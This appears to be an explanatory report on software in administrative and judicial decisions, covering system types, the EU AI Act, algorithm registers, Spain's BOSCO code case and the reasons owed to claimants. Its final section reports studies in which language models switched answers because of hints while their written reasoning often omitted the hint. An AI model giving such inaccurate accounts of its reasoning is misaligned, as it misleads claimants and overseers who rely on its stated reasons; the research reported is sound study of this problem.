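# Transparency and reliability indicators for AI in administrative and judicial decisions

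## Automated adjudication: the kinds of system and the stages of a decision

Automated adjudication is the use of software to decide individual legal cases, or to do part of that work. Adjudication means deciding a case by applying legal rules to its facts, and agencies do it as well as courts. Examples include a benefits office refusing a claim for sickness pay, an asylum caseworker deciding a claim, a judge setting bail, and a court officer ordering payment of an undisputed debt. Many people receive such decisions by letter or on a screen and never see a judge.

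The use of software in administrative and judicial decisions is usually called automated decision-making (ADM). Hofmann (2021), in *An Introduction to Automated Decision Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation*, applies the term to software that supports or replaces any element of a human decision, from a caseworker's search tool to a system that issues fines unattended. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that an agency "uses ADM" unless it also specifies which part of the decision the software handles. Software that supplies a summary, score, recommendation or draft to a person who then formally decides is called decision support. A decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved, in which case special legal safeguards apply, including those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

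### Where adjudication begins and ends

Policy-making sets a general rule, and adjudication applies it to an individual case. Software makes the two harder to tell apart, because a programmer who turns a benefits statute into code has to settle points that the statute leaves open, such as how to treat a month with no wage record, and the answer then governs every claim the software processes. Hofmann therefore argues that such software functions in practice like administrative rule-making, and that the legal conditions on it are distinct from those on each individual decision. A misreading of the statute written into the code harms everyone in the same position, not just the people whose cases one caseworker handles, until somebody finds it, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments.

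Enforcement targeting is the choice of whom to inspect, audit or investigate. A tax office that picks a return for audit has not yet decided what the taxpayer owes. A fraud flag on a pending benefit claim is harder to classify. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's set of worked examples on EU AI law, does not treat it as targeting, because the flag exposes the application to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal, and so influences whether the person gets the benefit. One could still call it targeting, since a human investigator takes over and may well clear the claimant. But the Commission's view seems right, because the claimant has already asked for a decision and the flag changes when and how she gets it.

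### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of system is a program that applies fixed rules people wrote in advance, such as paying a pension if the applicant is over 66 and has ten years of contributions. The same data always give the same result, and anyone who can read the code can trace the reason for it. One example is the roadside speed camera, which detects a violation and automatically mails a ticket to the car's registered owner. Hofmann cites it as a rare case of software that covers every stage of a decision.

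Systems that apply fixed rules suit law that leaves no room for judgment. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, a comparative study of automated refusals, Conticelli cites legislation from Catalonia and Andalusia suggesting that an agency may fully automate only decisions that involve no discretion. The weak point is translating the statute into code, because a program that misstates the law will misapply it to everyone.

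To build a statistical risk score, a developer takes a large number of past cases with recorded outcomes, and a computer works out how much weight to give each characteristic to predict those outcomes. The program then applies those weights to a new case and returns a number. Nobody has to write the if-then rules. Hofmann gives the example of a visa system that uses an applicant's characteristics to predict whether the visa will be granted or refused. Because such a model learns from past visa decisions, it predicts what officials would have done, whether or not they were right. A score also describes a group. If a defendant's risk of missing court is 30 per cent and the score is accurate, about thirty in every hundred people with similar records will fail to appear, but nobody can tell from the score whether this defendant will be one of them.

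Many American courts give judges a score of this kind at bail hearings. The European Commission gives a welfare example of a system that scores applicants for social housing or unemployment benefit on demographic, behavioural and financial data to predict fraud or long-term dependency.

A language model is also built by machine learning, but it is trained on a very large body of text, from which it learns to continue a passage piece by piece. Given a case file and an instruction, it can summarise, translate, answer questions or draft a judgment. It composes new sentences instead of retrieving old ones, so it can leave out a fact or add one, and two runs on the same file can differ. The UK Home Office uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in two asylum tools. Asylum Policy Search, in full use since July 2025, finds and summarises guidance on the claimant's country. Asylum Case Summarisation,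 which followed in April 2026, condenses the transcript of the claimant's interview. The rollout dates come from *AI in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, whose later investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, reports that the Home Office uses the tools in every asylum decision.

A single procedure can use all three kinds of system. Fixed rules may reject incomplete forms, a score may set the order of the queue, and a language model may summarise the cases that reach the caseworker.

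### The stages of a decision

A claim for sickness benefit passes through roughly seven stages, though simple cases skip some and difficult ones move back and forth between them. The agency first collects facts from the claimant's form, its databases and sometimes an interview. Software can run the form, cross-check the databases and transcribe the interview. Someone then summarises the file, and someone chooses which cases to handle first or examine more closely. After that, an official or a program may score the claim or recommend an outcome. The decision is made next, followed by the written reasons, which a language model can draft. Finally, another official or a court reviews the result and may use software to search the file.

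Hofmann (2021) found automated decision-making most common in the early stages, agenda-setting and investigation, and observed that results from those stages can pre-define the decision. The dispute over the British asylum tools is mainly about whether this happens. Norris (2026), the responsible Home Office minister, describes the summarising tool in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, as a casework aid that decision-makers cannot use to decide a claim. In an earlier answer, Norris explained that the search tool supplies "the policy basis for decisions". Open Rights Group objects that both tools write new text and can therefore filter or omit relevant facts. The two positions are compatible, because the tools return no verdict but a caseworker who relies on a summary decides on the facts it kept. How much this matters depends on how often caseworkers go back to the transcript.

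The same doubt arises with recommendations. In one of Conticelli's two hypothetical cases, Ms Tramp applies for a licence to run a newspaper kiosk, and an AI program gives the local authority an opinion on her application. The opinion is formally preliminary and the authority has a good deal of discretion, but the opinion may settle the matter in practice, and nobody can tell from the legal form of the procedure whether it did.

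### Reasons, review and appeal

Conticelli's other case comes from real events in the Netherlands. A restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille, applies on a government platform for a bonus to cover losses from the COVID pandemic. The platform shows her a page with the message that she does not qualify. She cannot correct the form or submit it again. When she asks the office, she learns that the page was the formal refusal. Nobody gave her a hearing before or after it, and the page gave no reason. Lawyers then have to ask whether a web page is a decision she can challenge, whether it is final or preliminary, and whether it needed to include reasons. Conticelli concludes that a refusal with neither reasons nor a hearing is likely to be open to challenge, provided the applicant meets the ordinary conditions for bringing a case.

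The duty to give reasons requires the decision-maker to state which facts it found, which rule it applied and how these led to the outcome. The reasons help the person affected judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, and they help whoever hears the challenge.

People can commonly challenge a decision in three ways, though the names and boundaries differ between countries. In an internal review, a second official of the same agency re-examines the case and can replace the decision. An appeal goes to a separate body, such as a tribunal or a higher court. Many appeal bodies can make their own findings of fact and substitute their own decision, while others hear only points of law. Judicial review is narrower. A court examines whether the agency had the power to decide, followed a fair procedure, considered what the law required and reached a rational result. If the court finds a flaw, it will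 typically annul the decision and send the case back to the agency, which may then lawfully reach the same outcome if it corrects the flaw.

Internal review, appeal and judicial review each work differently once software is involved. An internal reviewer who reruns a fixed-rule program on the same data will get the same refusal, so her review is useful only if she re-examines the facts or the statute. Appeal bodies see only the cases that people bring, and a person who was given no reasons for a decision has little basis for an appeal. Judicial review is well suited to correcting a fault in the code, because a ruling that the encoded rule misstates the law matters for every case decided under that rule. However, somebody has to discover the fault first.

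### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and places detailed duties on those in its high-risk class. That class includes systems intended to evaluate a person's eligibility for public benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital-rights group, lists duties on data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, robustness and accuracy. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for these benefit and court uses to 2 December 2027.

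A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, points out that this exception does not cover systems that profile individuals. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these tests. The table groups the Commission's examples for benefits and courts by stage. The court examples come from its *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. Both sets are illustrations, and the Commission does not present them as systems in use.

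| Stage | High-risk | Outside the high-risk class |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting facts | Cross-checking databases to generate a decision on eligibility | Transcribing a court hearing; translating an application |
| Summarising the file | Grouping facts, as part of a system that also suggests text for the decision | Summarising medical reports that the case handler must still review |
| Choosing which cases get attention | Flagging benefit claims for a fraud check; ranking housing applicants by urgency | Assigning cases to judges by specialisation and workload |
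| Scoring or recommending | Recommending that a claimant receive unemployment benefit; suggesting how precedents apply to the facts | Searching a case-law database by keyword |
| Deciding | Drafting decisions in small claims | Verifying payment of court fees |
| Writing reasons | Drafting the reasoning of a judgment | Proofreading a judgment that the judge wrote |
| Checking and review | Assessing whether a claim is admissible, even if court staff check the result | Listing factual points that a judge's draft does not address |

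Whether a system is exempt depends broadly on how much it influences the outcome, and in places on an assumption about what people do. The tool that summarises medical reports is exempt because the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. If handlers read only the summary, the reason for the exemption no longer holds.

It is unclear whether the Act covers systems that apply fixed rules. The 2026 amendment lists expert systems among AI technologies, but a recital to the original Act excludes from the definition of AI any system that only executes rules defined solely by people. Conticelli also sees difficulties in bringing the bonus platform within the Act. A refusal made without human involvement could therefore fall outside duties that apply to a simple flagging tool.

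A system already in service before December 2027 comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. One reason for the postponement is that technical standards are missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

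### Three questions

Mrs Ratatouille never finds out whether she was refused the bonus because of a mistake she made on the form, so she cannot tell whether the refusal was correct. No official considered her application, so she has no one to ask about it. An asylum seeker whose refusal is signed by a caseworker has such an official to ask only if the caseworker did more than sign what the software had prepared. An outsider therefore needs to know whether anyone can inspect such a decision, whether it is correct, and who made it.

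## Public disclosure of the systems in use

A computer program can be transparent to one person and opaque to another. The programmer who maintains a benefits system can read all of its code, while a claimant whose application it refuses may not know that it exists. Transparency is therefore best defined by who can learn what about a system and what they can do with that knowledge. One document will rarely serve everyone, because a claimant wants to know whether an appeal is worth the trouble, a journalist looks for a fault that affects thousands of people, and a court may have to compare the code with the statute.

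Most people will never look up a system, so public disclosure works largely through intermediaries. When the British government asked members of the public about publishing information on its algorithms, they liked the idea but wanted specialists to scrutinise the information on their behalf, according to the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*. Public disclosure covers the system as a whole, unlike the reasons given to a claimant, which concern her own case.

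An agency can disclose that a system exists, how it works, or how well it performs. People who know that a system exists can ask questions about it. If they also know how it works, from a description or the code, they can check whether it complies with the law. They need performance figures, such as the share of eligible claimants it refuses, to learn how often it makes mistakes. Agencies often disclose one of these without the others. For example, drivers know that speed cameras exist and roughly how they work, but few know how often a camera misreads a number plate.

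### Where opacity comes from

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity (secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the complexity of the model), and each needs a different remedy.

An agency may keep a program secret to make fraud harder, and a supplier may keep it secret from competitors. A register entry or a court order can end the secrecy, but most claimants and judges cannot read code, so they still need a plain description or an expert to read it for them.

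Some systems are too complex even for experts to understand by inspecting them. If a risk score adds up ten weighted characteristics, a statistician can see how much each one counts. But a language model computes its output from billions of numbers, and an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about how the model will summarise an asylum interview. For such a model, the useful information to disclose is how it performed when tested on cases with known answers. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a comparison of national legal systems, Ferrari Zumbini argues that full disclosure of a system's workings may achieve little if it gives people large amounts of technical material they cannot understand.

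### Registers and impact assessments

A register of algorithms is a public list with an entry for each system. The British register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies fill in and publish on the government website, GOV.UK. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes its two tiers as a plain-language summary for the general public and a longer part for experts. Central government departments must publish records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and for tools that deal with the public directly. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to do the same.

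The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, but no statute required agencies to use it. A missing entry in a voluntary register is weak evidence that an agency has no algorithmic system.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that a federal department completes before it puts an automated decision system into service. The answers are scored separately for risk and for precautions. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available precaution points may take 15 per cent off its risk score. The final score places the system at one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards. At the two highest levels, a human must take the final decision. The department then publishes the results. Two of the questions ask whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether its workings are hard to explain, which are close to two of Burrell's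 forms of opacity, secrecy and complexity. However, the department answers the questions itself, and the score reflects the stakes and the planned precautions, so a system with a low score may still make many mistakes.

| What an outsider may want to know | UK record | Dutch register entry | Canadian assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Organisation, team and supplier | Organisation and supplier | Department and project |
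| What part the system plays | Place in the decision process, human review, appeal route | Purpose, legal basis, human intervention | Whether it assists or replaces human judgment; routes of recourse |
| How it works | Data, model and technical design | Data and technical design, with room for a link to the code | Type and source of data; whether the algorithm is secret or hard to explain |
| How well it performs | Free-text field on model performance | No separate heading | Questions on data quality and bias testing, but no error rate |
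| When it came into use | Current phase and date of publication | Start date | Due before the system enters service |

The number of British records has grown quickly. *Working in the open*, a government progress page, reported over 70 in May 2025. By April 2026 the number had reached 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, and the GOV.UK index page *Document type* lists 155.

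It is harder to establish how much these records leave out. The government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every relevant tool that its departments had identified by March 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that it kept the promise. But the departments drew up the list themselves, so any tool they overlooked would not count as missing. The promise also excluded the public bodies attached to departments, some of which decide individual cases. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) set out a plan to include more of these bodies.

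The gap in disclosure is larger in local government. English councils decide who gets social housing and help with council tax. The GOV.UK search page *Algorithmic transparency records* lists 37 organisations, including nine local councils, while England has more than 300 councils. Some unlisted councils may not use any tool that qualifies, but outsiders cannot tell which ones.

The number of published records can rise without more disclosure of the systems used in adjudication. Sample entries in *Algorithmic transparency records* include a telephone agent, a drafting aid for government press staff and a chatbot for questions about public services. The sample entry closest to an individual decision is a tool that helps probation staff search their contact logs.

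A legal or policy duty to publish information does not ensure that people can find it. Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers led from the University of Sydney found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

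### The BOSCO case

The fullest legal test of how much an agency must disclose comes from Spain. Poorer households there get a discount on their electricity bills, called the *bono social*, and since 2017 a government computer program called BOSCO has decided who qualifies. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO checks them and returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. No official considers the application. A red flag comes without reasons unless BOSCO could not complete the check. In November 2024 the Spanish data protection authority classed the result as a solely automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation.

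Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public institutions, began hearing from people whom BOSCO had wrongly refused. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), published by the European free-software group FSFE, gives the example of a retired widow who was entitled to the discount even though her income exceeded the usual limit. BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio also told the courts that the program required large families to give a form of consent that the regulations did not. Since the case concerned access to the code, the judges did not have to decide whether these were errors.

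Nobody has published a figure for how many people BOSCO wrongly refused. The low take-up of the discount doesn't provide one, because those who went without it include people who never applied. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) put the number of recipients at 1.1 million out of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries, while FSFE gives about 1.5 million out of 4.5 million. Civio blamed the low take-up on the complicated application process and poor information as well as the software.

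In 2018 Civio asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's source code, technical specification, test results and any other documents showing how it worked. Spain's transparency council ordered the release of everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property. Civio reported that the documents showed the software turning down eligible applicants. These documents were therefore enough to expose some of the program's faults, and Civio went to court for the code to find out whether there were others.

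Civio lost twice in the lower courts, which accepted the intellectual property argument against releasing the source code and added a security argument based on expert reports from the government side. A ministry official warned that attackers who studied the code could reach tax and social security records, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) recounts the second defeat. The transparency council had meanwhile changed its mind about access to algorithms and withdrew from the case before the final hearing.

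On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts and ordered the government to give Civio the code. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025) holds that access to public information is a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. An authority that relies on the exceptions for property or security must weigh the harm it fears against the public interest in disclosure. The lower courts had not weighed the two.

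Several features of BOSCO counted in favour of disclosure. It decides on a social right without an official or stated reasons, and one mistake in it repeats across every similar application. Spain also had no independent authority to check such programs. The court reasoned that the grounds for an automated decision lie in the parameters written into the code, so a general description of what the program does could not show exactly whether the program followed the law.

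Civio (2025) announced that the ruling now applies to any algorithm that public administrations use in ways that affect citizens. That goes further than the judgment, under which transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code. The case for releasing the code would be weaker if a private supplier's tool advised an official who then gave her own reasons. Still, a Spanish authority can no longer refuse merely by naming an exception. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, reports that Civio is preparing further requests, including some about algorithms in social security and the public employment services.

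The law elsewhere in Europe is uneven. French law has treated the source code of administrative algorithms as an administrative document since 2016, although FSFE notes that French courts have blocked access in some later cases. A Dutch court refused to release the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates. The app makes no decisions about people, so the refusal is weak evidence of how the court would treat a program like BOSCO.

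### Objections to disclosure

Officials often object that people who know how a system works will game it. This can justify withholding some details of a fraud score, but it is a poor argument for withholding eligibility rules. The income limit for an energy discount is already in the regulations, and an agency can guard against applicants who lie about their income by checking it. With a fraud score, dishonest claimants who learn that the system flags a particular pattern of bank transfers can change the pattern, which makes the score less useful. An agency therefore has a reason to withhold the exact indicators and thresholds from the public, but it can show them to an inspector in confidence. It has much less reason to hide the existence of the score, the broad types of data it uses or the share of flagged people who turn out to be honest. In the BOSCO case, the lower court had cited the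 protection of inspection work as a ground for secrecy, but the Supreme Court found no reasoning to support it.

The Tribunal Supremo answered the security argument more fully. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had advised that publishing source code makes the weaknesses of any program more serious. The court did not reject this as a finding of fact, but replied that a risk common to all programs cannot by itself justify a refusal, because nobody could then obtain the code of any program. It added that outside readers may find flaws early enough for the agency to correct them, and pointed to the published code of Spain's COVID contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code also contained no applicants' data. The court's reasoning seems right for a small program that checks eligibility, but an agency that could point to a specific, serious weakness would have a better case for delaying release until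 it had fixed the problem.

Trade secrets matter more when a private company owns the software. The Spanish state owned BOSCO and was not trying to sell it, so the usual argument that intellectual property protection lets creators recover their investment had little force. By contrast, a company that sells risk scores to several governments has something to lose from disclosure. Ferrari Zumbini finds that most of the legal systems in her comparison nevertheless put transparency above trade secrets when a person's rights are at stake. The Spanish judges suggested a compromise in which anyone inspecting the code signs an undertaking to keep it confidential and use it only for checking. The public must then rely on the inspector's conclusions. An agency can avoid much of the dispute by writing a right of inspection into the purchase contract.

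The strongest objection to publishing source code is that it reveals little about a learned model. BOSCO applies fixed rules, so a reader can compare its code with the regulation line by line. The code and weights of a model that scores people for fraud risk do not show whether its scores are accurate. An agency that rents a language model from a supplier may not even have the weights to publish.

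Source code can show which data enter a score and the threshold above which the system flags a case, and the agency should answer for both choices. Outsiders need other material to examine the rest of the system. *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* treats policies, inputs and outputs, training data and source code as separate objects of scrutiny. An outsider who can submit test cases can change one fact at a time and check whether the result changes, without seeing any code. An agency that uses a commercial language model can publish the model's name and version, the instructions it gives the model, and the results of its own tests.

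### Measuring disclosure

An outsider could judge a country's disclosure by three indicators: the share of deployed systems that appear in the register, the delay between deployment and registration, and the share of entries that state an error rate.

Calculating the share of systems that are registered requires a count of all systems in use, which the register cannot supply. Researchers have to find systems through other sources, such as procurement notices, budgets or freedom of information requests, and then check whether they are in the register. If they found 40 systems and 26 had entries, the estimated coverage would be 65 per cent. This estimate would probably be too high if they relied on procurement notices, because large purchased systems are easier to find, and perhaps more likely to be registered, than a spreadsheet model that an official built in-house. Registers kept by outsiders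 can help researchers find systems. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) includes a case study of one such register, Chile's Algoritmos Públicos, which a university runs.

The publication delay should run from the first day the system handled real cases to the day its entry appeared. A median based only on published entries would understate the delay for an agency that never registers its most overdue systems, so the calculation has to include unregistered systems as still awaiting publication. The GOV.UK search page gives the publication date and the current phase, such as pilot or production, but no deployment date. The Dutch register has a field for the start date, so the delay can be calculated wherever agencies fill it in. In Canada, the delay should never be positive, since publication is due before the system enters service.

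The share of entries that state an error rate should cover only systems in live use. An entry should count as stating one only if it gives a number and explains how many cases the agency tested, when it tested them, and what it treated as the right outcome. A statement such as "The tool performed well in testing" would not qualify. The British template has a free-text field where agencies could give this figure, so someone has to open every record to see whether they have. A required numeric field that also accepts "not measured" would let anyone calculate the share in minutes and would show which agencies had deployed a system without testing it.

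## Reasons given to the person affected

A claimant who is turned down wants to know why and whether the agency made a mistake. An "explanation" of the decision can mean three different things. A legal justification gives the facts and the rule that led to the outcome, as the duty to give reasons requires. A causal explanation describes how the software reached its output, from the data it read to the steps it carried out. Information for contesting the decision helps her show that it may be wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, require such information to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to win it.

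### One refusal explained three ways

Suppose an agency refuses a benefit because its records show a monthly income of 1,240 and the limit is 1,200. The employer and the tax office both reported the same payment of 90, and the program counted it twice. The claimant really earned 1,150 and was entitled to the benefit.

The legal justification would read: "Your income in March was 1,240. The limit is 1,200. We therefore refuse your claim." It is complete in form but wrong, because the income figure is false. A claimant who knows her exact income can object at once, but one with irregular shifts may well assume that the agency added up her income correctly. If the agency wrote only that her income was too high, she would have no figure to check.

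How much a causal explanation reveals depends on how far back it traces the decision. The agency could accurately tell her that the program adds up all income records for the month and refuses the claim if the total exceeds 1,200, and she would find nothing wrong with that. She could spot the mistake only if the explanation included the records that went into the total.

To contest the refusal, she needs a list of the payments with the date, amount and source of each. Two payments of 90 from one employer on the same day would stand out. This list is the document most likely to get the refusal reversed, even though it contains no reasoning. She still needs the justification to see why the error matters. If the duplicate payment had been 30, her corrected income would have been 1,210 and the refusal would still have stood.

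### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what change in the input would have changed the output. For example, a claimant might read, "We would have granted your claim if your income had been 1,200 or less." Typically, a program tries altered versions of a person's data and keeps the smallest change that reverses the outcome. The program does not need access to the inside of the model, so the method works for complex risk scores as well as fixed rules. A layperson can understand the resulting explanation.

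That sentence is true but unhelpful, because it treats the 1,240 as correct. It implies that she needed to earn 40 less, when she had already earned 90 less than the agency thought. The search changes the total without checking where it came from. Huang and Grote therefore consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

Counterfactuals are more useful against discrimination. If changing only a claimant's nationality turns a refusal into a grant, she has strong grounds for complaint. However, many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and an agency that chooses which one to disclose can choose one that doesn't reveal discrimination. Checking them all soon becomes laborious, because characteristics have to be tested in combination as well as separately. Changing a woman's sex alone, or her race alone, may leave a refusal in place while changing both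 reverses it. Five such characteristics give 31 combinations to test. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove a further limit of counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual may show that a nearly identical applicant would have succeeded. If the law should treat both applicants alike, the system makes a mistake somewhere near this case, but the mistake may concern the other applicant. Sometimes the law should treat them differently, as when a lender accepts an 18-year-old and refuses a 17-year-old.

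They argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. One is incorrect data whose correction would change the outcome, like the duplicate payment. Another is relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as the early drafts of a student whom a program accuses of cheating. The last is disagreement between models that are equally well supported. If 30 out of 100 equally well-supported fraud models clear a claimant and 70 flag her, at least 30 are wrong about her, whether or not she committed fraud. An agency that used one of the 70 would have to explain why its model deserves more trust. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that people be able to see the data used about them and test other inputs.

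### What the law requires

Automation does not reduce the duty to give reasons. In nearly all the legal systems that Ferrari Zumbini compared, an automated refusal without reasons is unlawful. The systems differ on whether the agency may supply the reasons later, in court. English law permits this. American law allows an agency to elaborate on the reason it originally gave but not to offer a new one, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026). In Italy and Spain, reasons added in court would not make the decision lawful. Such reasons may help the judge, but they arrive after the claimant has had to decide whether to sue.

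*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22) is the main European ruling on explaining automated decisions. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. When she asked how the assessment was made, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, but the score it showed her was very good, so the explanation did not match the refusal.

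The Court held that under the General Data Protection Regulation CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. This right exists mainly to let people contest a decision, so the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the company must explain even a complicated system. The Court added that the Vienna court hearing the case could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted much more, including the formula, CK's value on each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

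A counterfactual could therefore satisfy this right without revealing that a payment was counted twice. The Court dealt with the accuracy of the data under a separate part of the same article, which gives people access to their personal data. The claimant in the example needs both the explanation and her data, and an agency could save her a second request by sending them together. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

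The ruling concerns fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that an official bases on the output of a high-risk system. A person significantly affected by such a decision can ask the body that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if she considers the decision harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. But an agency might describe the role of a fraud score without explaining why the score was high. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and it does not cover systems outside the high-risk class. The simple income check may be one of those systems. Because the article depends on the high-risk class, people may be unable to rely on it until the rules for that class take effect in December 2027.

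Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, set a broader requirement in a 2019 case about a program that assigned teachers to schools. It ruled that the algorithm must be knowable, meaning that people must be able to learn who wrote it, how they developed it, how it decides, what priorities it follows and which data it treats as relevant. The agency must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it. Ferrari Zumbini reports that a 2025 Italian statute now requires public authorities to keep the operation of their AI systems understandable and their use traceable. Knowing the algorithm would help a teacher who suspects that the program ranks preferences in the wrong order, but it would not by itself reveal an error in her own file.

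### Automated refusals in Hungary

*Automation in Action* (Csatlós, 2025) examines court files and automated decisions from the region around Szeged in Hungary, where programs apply fixed rules to data from public registers. In one case, a parent lost a childcare benefit. The decision named the child, cited two legal provisions and stated that "the above-mentioned circumstance" had ended the entitlement, but it had mentioned no circumstance. There were three possibilities under the law: the child had turned three, twins had reached the end of compulsory education, or a child with a disability or permanent illness had turned ten. The parent sued, arguing that nothing in the family's situation had changed. The court learned only from the authority's defence that the disabled child had turned ten. The outcome was correct, but stating this reason in the decision might have prevented the lawsuit.

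Inadequate reasons did more harm in disputes over the electoral register. The system rejects applications that do not match official records, sometimes because of a misspelt name or a wrong birthplace. An applicant who knew about the error could have corrected it and reapplied, but many learned of it only from the court's order, often after the deadline had passed. The court could usually only confirm that the rejection was lawful.

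Hungary's supreme court has held that neither the authority's defence nor the judgment can make up for reasons missing from a decision. Csatlós nevertheless found judges reconstructing the reasons from the defence. A person can ask for a full procedure within five days of an automated decision, but the decisions often don't mention this.

Only one automated decision in the cases studied was reversed. Medical records wrongly showed that a patient could use public transport, so the system refused to reimburse private travel. The patient sent in a medical certificate, and the authority checked with the hospital and corrected the data. The decisions on travel costs gave more detail than the one on childcare, which may have helped the patient see what to dispute.

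The study cannot show how common such refusals are, because Csatlós selected the cases from one region and most came from people who had gone to court. But Hungary sets the content of automated decisions centrally, so claimants in other regions probably receive similar decisions.

### Machine-written reasons and the standard for officials

A language model would write a better letter than these templates. It could name the child, give the date of the tenth birthday and cite the right provision. Olsen, Slosser and colleagues argue in *What's in the Box?* (2019) that reasons of this quality are sufficient, whether a person or a machine drafted them. They developed the argument in a 2021 book chapter of the same title.

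They argue that the law requires an agency to give a legal justification, because the claimant and a court can check one against the law. No law requires the agency to describe what went on in a caseworker's brain, and a complete account of a model's calculations would not connect the outcome to the law. They therefore want one minimum standard for people and machines, with the agency fully responsible either way. They support efforts to make algorithms more transparent, but don't think agencies should have to wait for those efforts to succeed.

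The reasons human judges give can conflict with their decisions. *Judge AI* (2026) compares a GPT model with judges and law students on a war-crimes appeal. It reports that some judges reversed a conviction although their written reasoning suggested that they meant to uphold it.

To maintain the standard, the chapter proposes mixing machine drafts with human ones. In one version, the agency randomly divides its cases between a program and a team of officials, and a senior official finalises all the drafts. In another, which the chapter calls an administrative Turing test, a program and an official each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official who does not know which draft the program wrote finalises the more convincing one. The finished decisions go back into the program's training data, so that it can learn, for example, that the agency has begun to accept a newly recognised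 illness as serious.

Blind comparison prevents the senior official from trusting or distrusting a draft because of its source. If the two drafts reach different outcomes, she can also see that the case is difficult. But she judges the drafts by how convincing they are. If the file shows an income of 1,240, the program and the official will probably both write a convincing refusal, and she will approve one of them unless she checks the payments. An official also still has to draft every case, so the second version saves little drafting time and an agency would probably use it only on a sample.

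The human standard poses a further difficulty. The chapter notes that Danish law requires reasons to be truthful and to correctly state the grounds that support the decision. But a draft can meet every requirement of form and still give reasons that did not influence the outcome.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output. Researchers often test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

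*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Over 41,832 runs, the share of hints acknowledged ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best, so the choice of model matters a great deal. When the hint was a user's suggested answer, the models acknowledged it 53.9 per cent of the time. In an agency, a colleague's note on the file favouring refusal might have a similar effect.

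Many recent models write working notes before they answer. Young searched the notes and the answers for keywords acknowledging what had influenced the model, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the notes but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. The claimant would normally receive only the answer. An agency that kept the notes would have better evidence of what influenced the model, although some suppliers do not release them.

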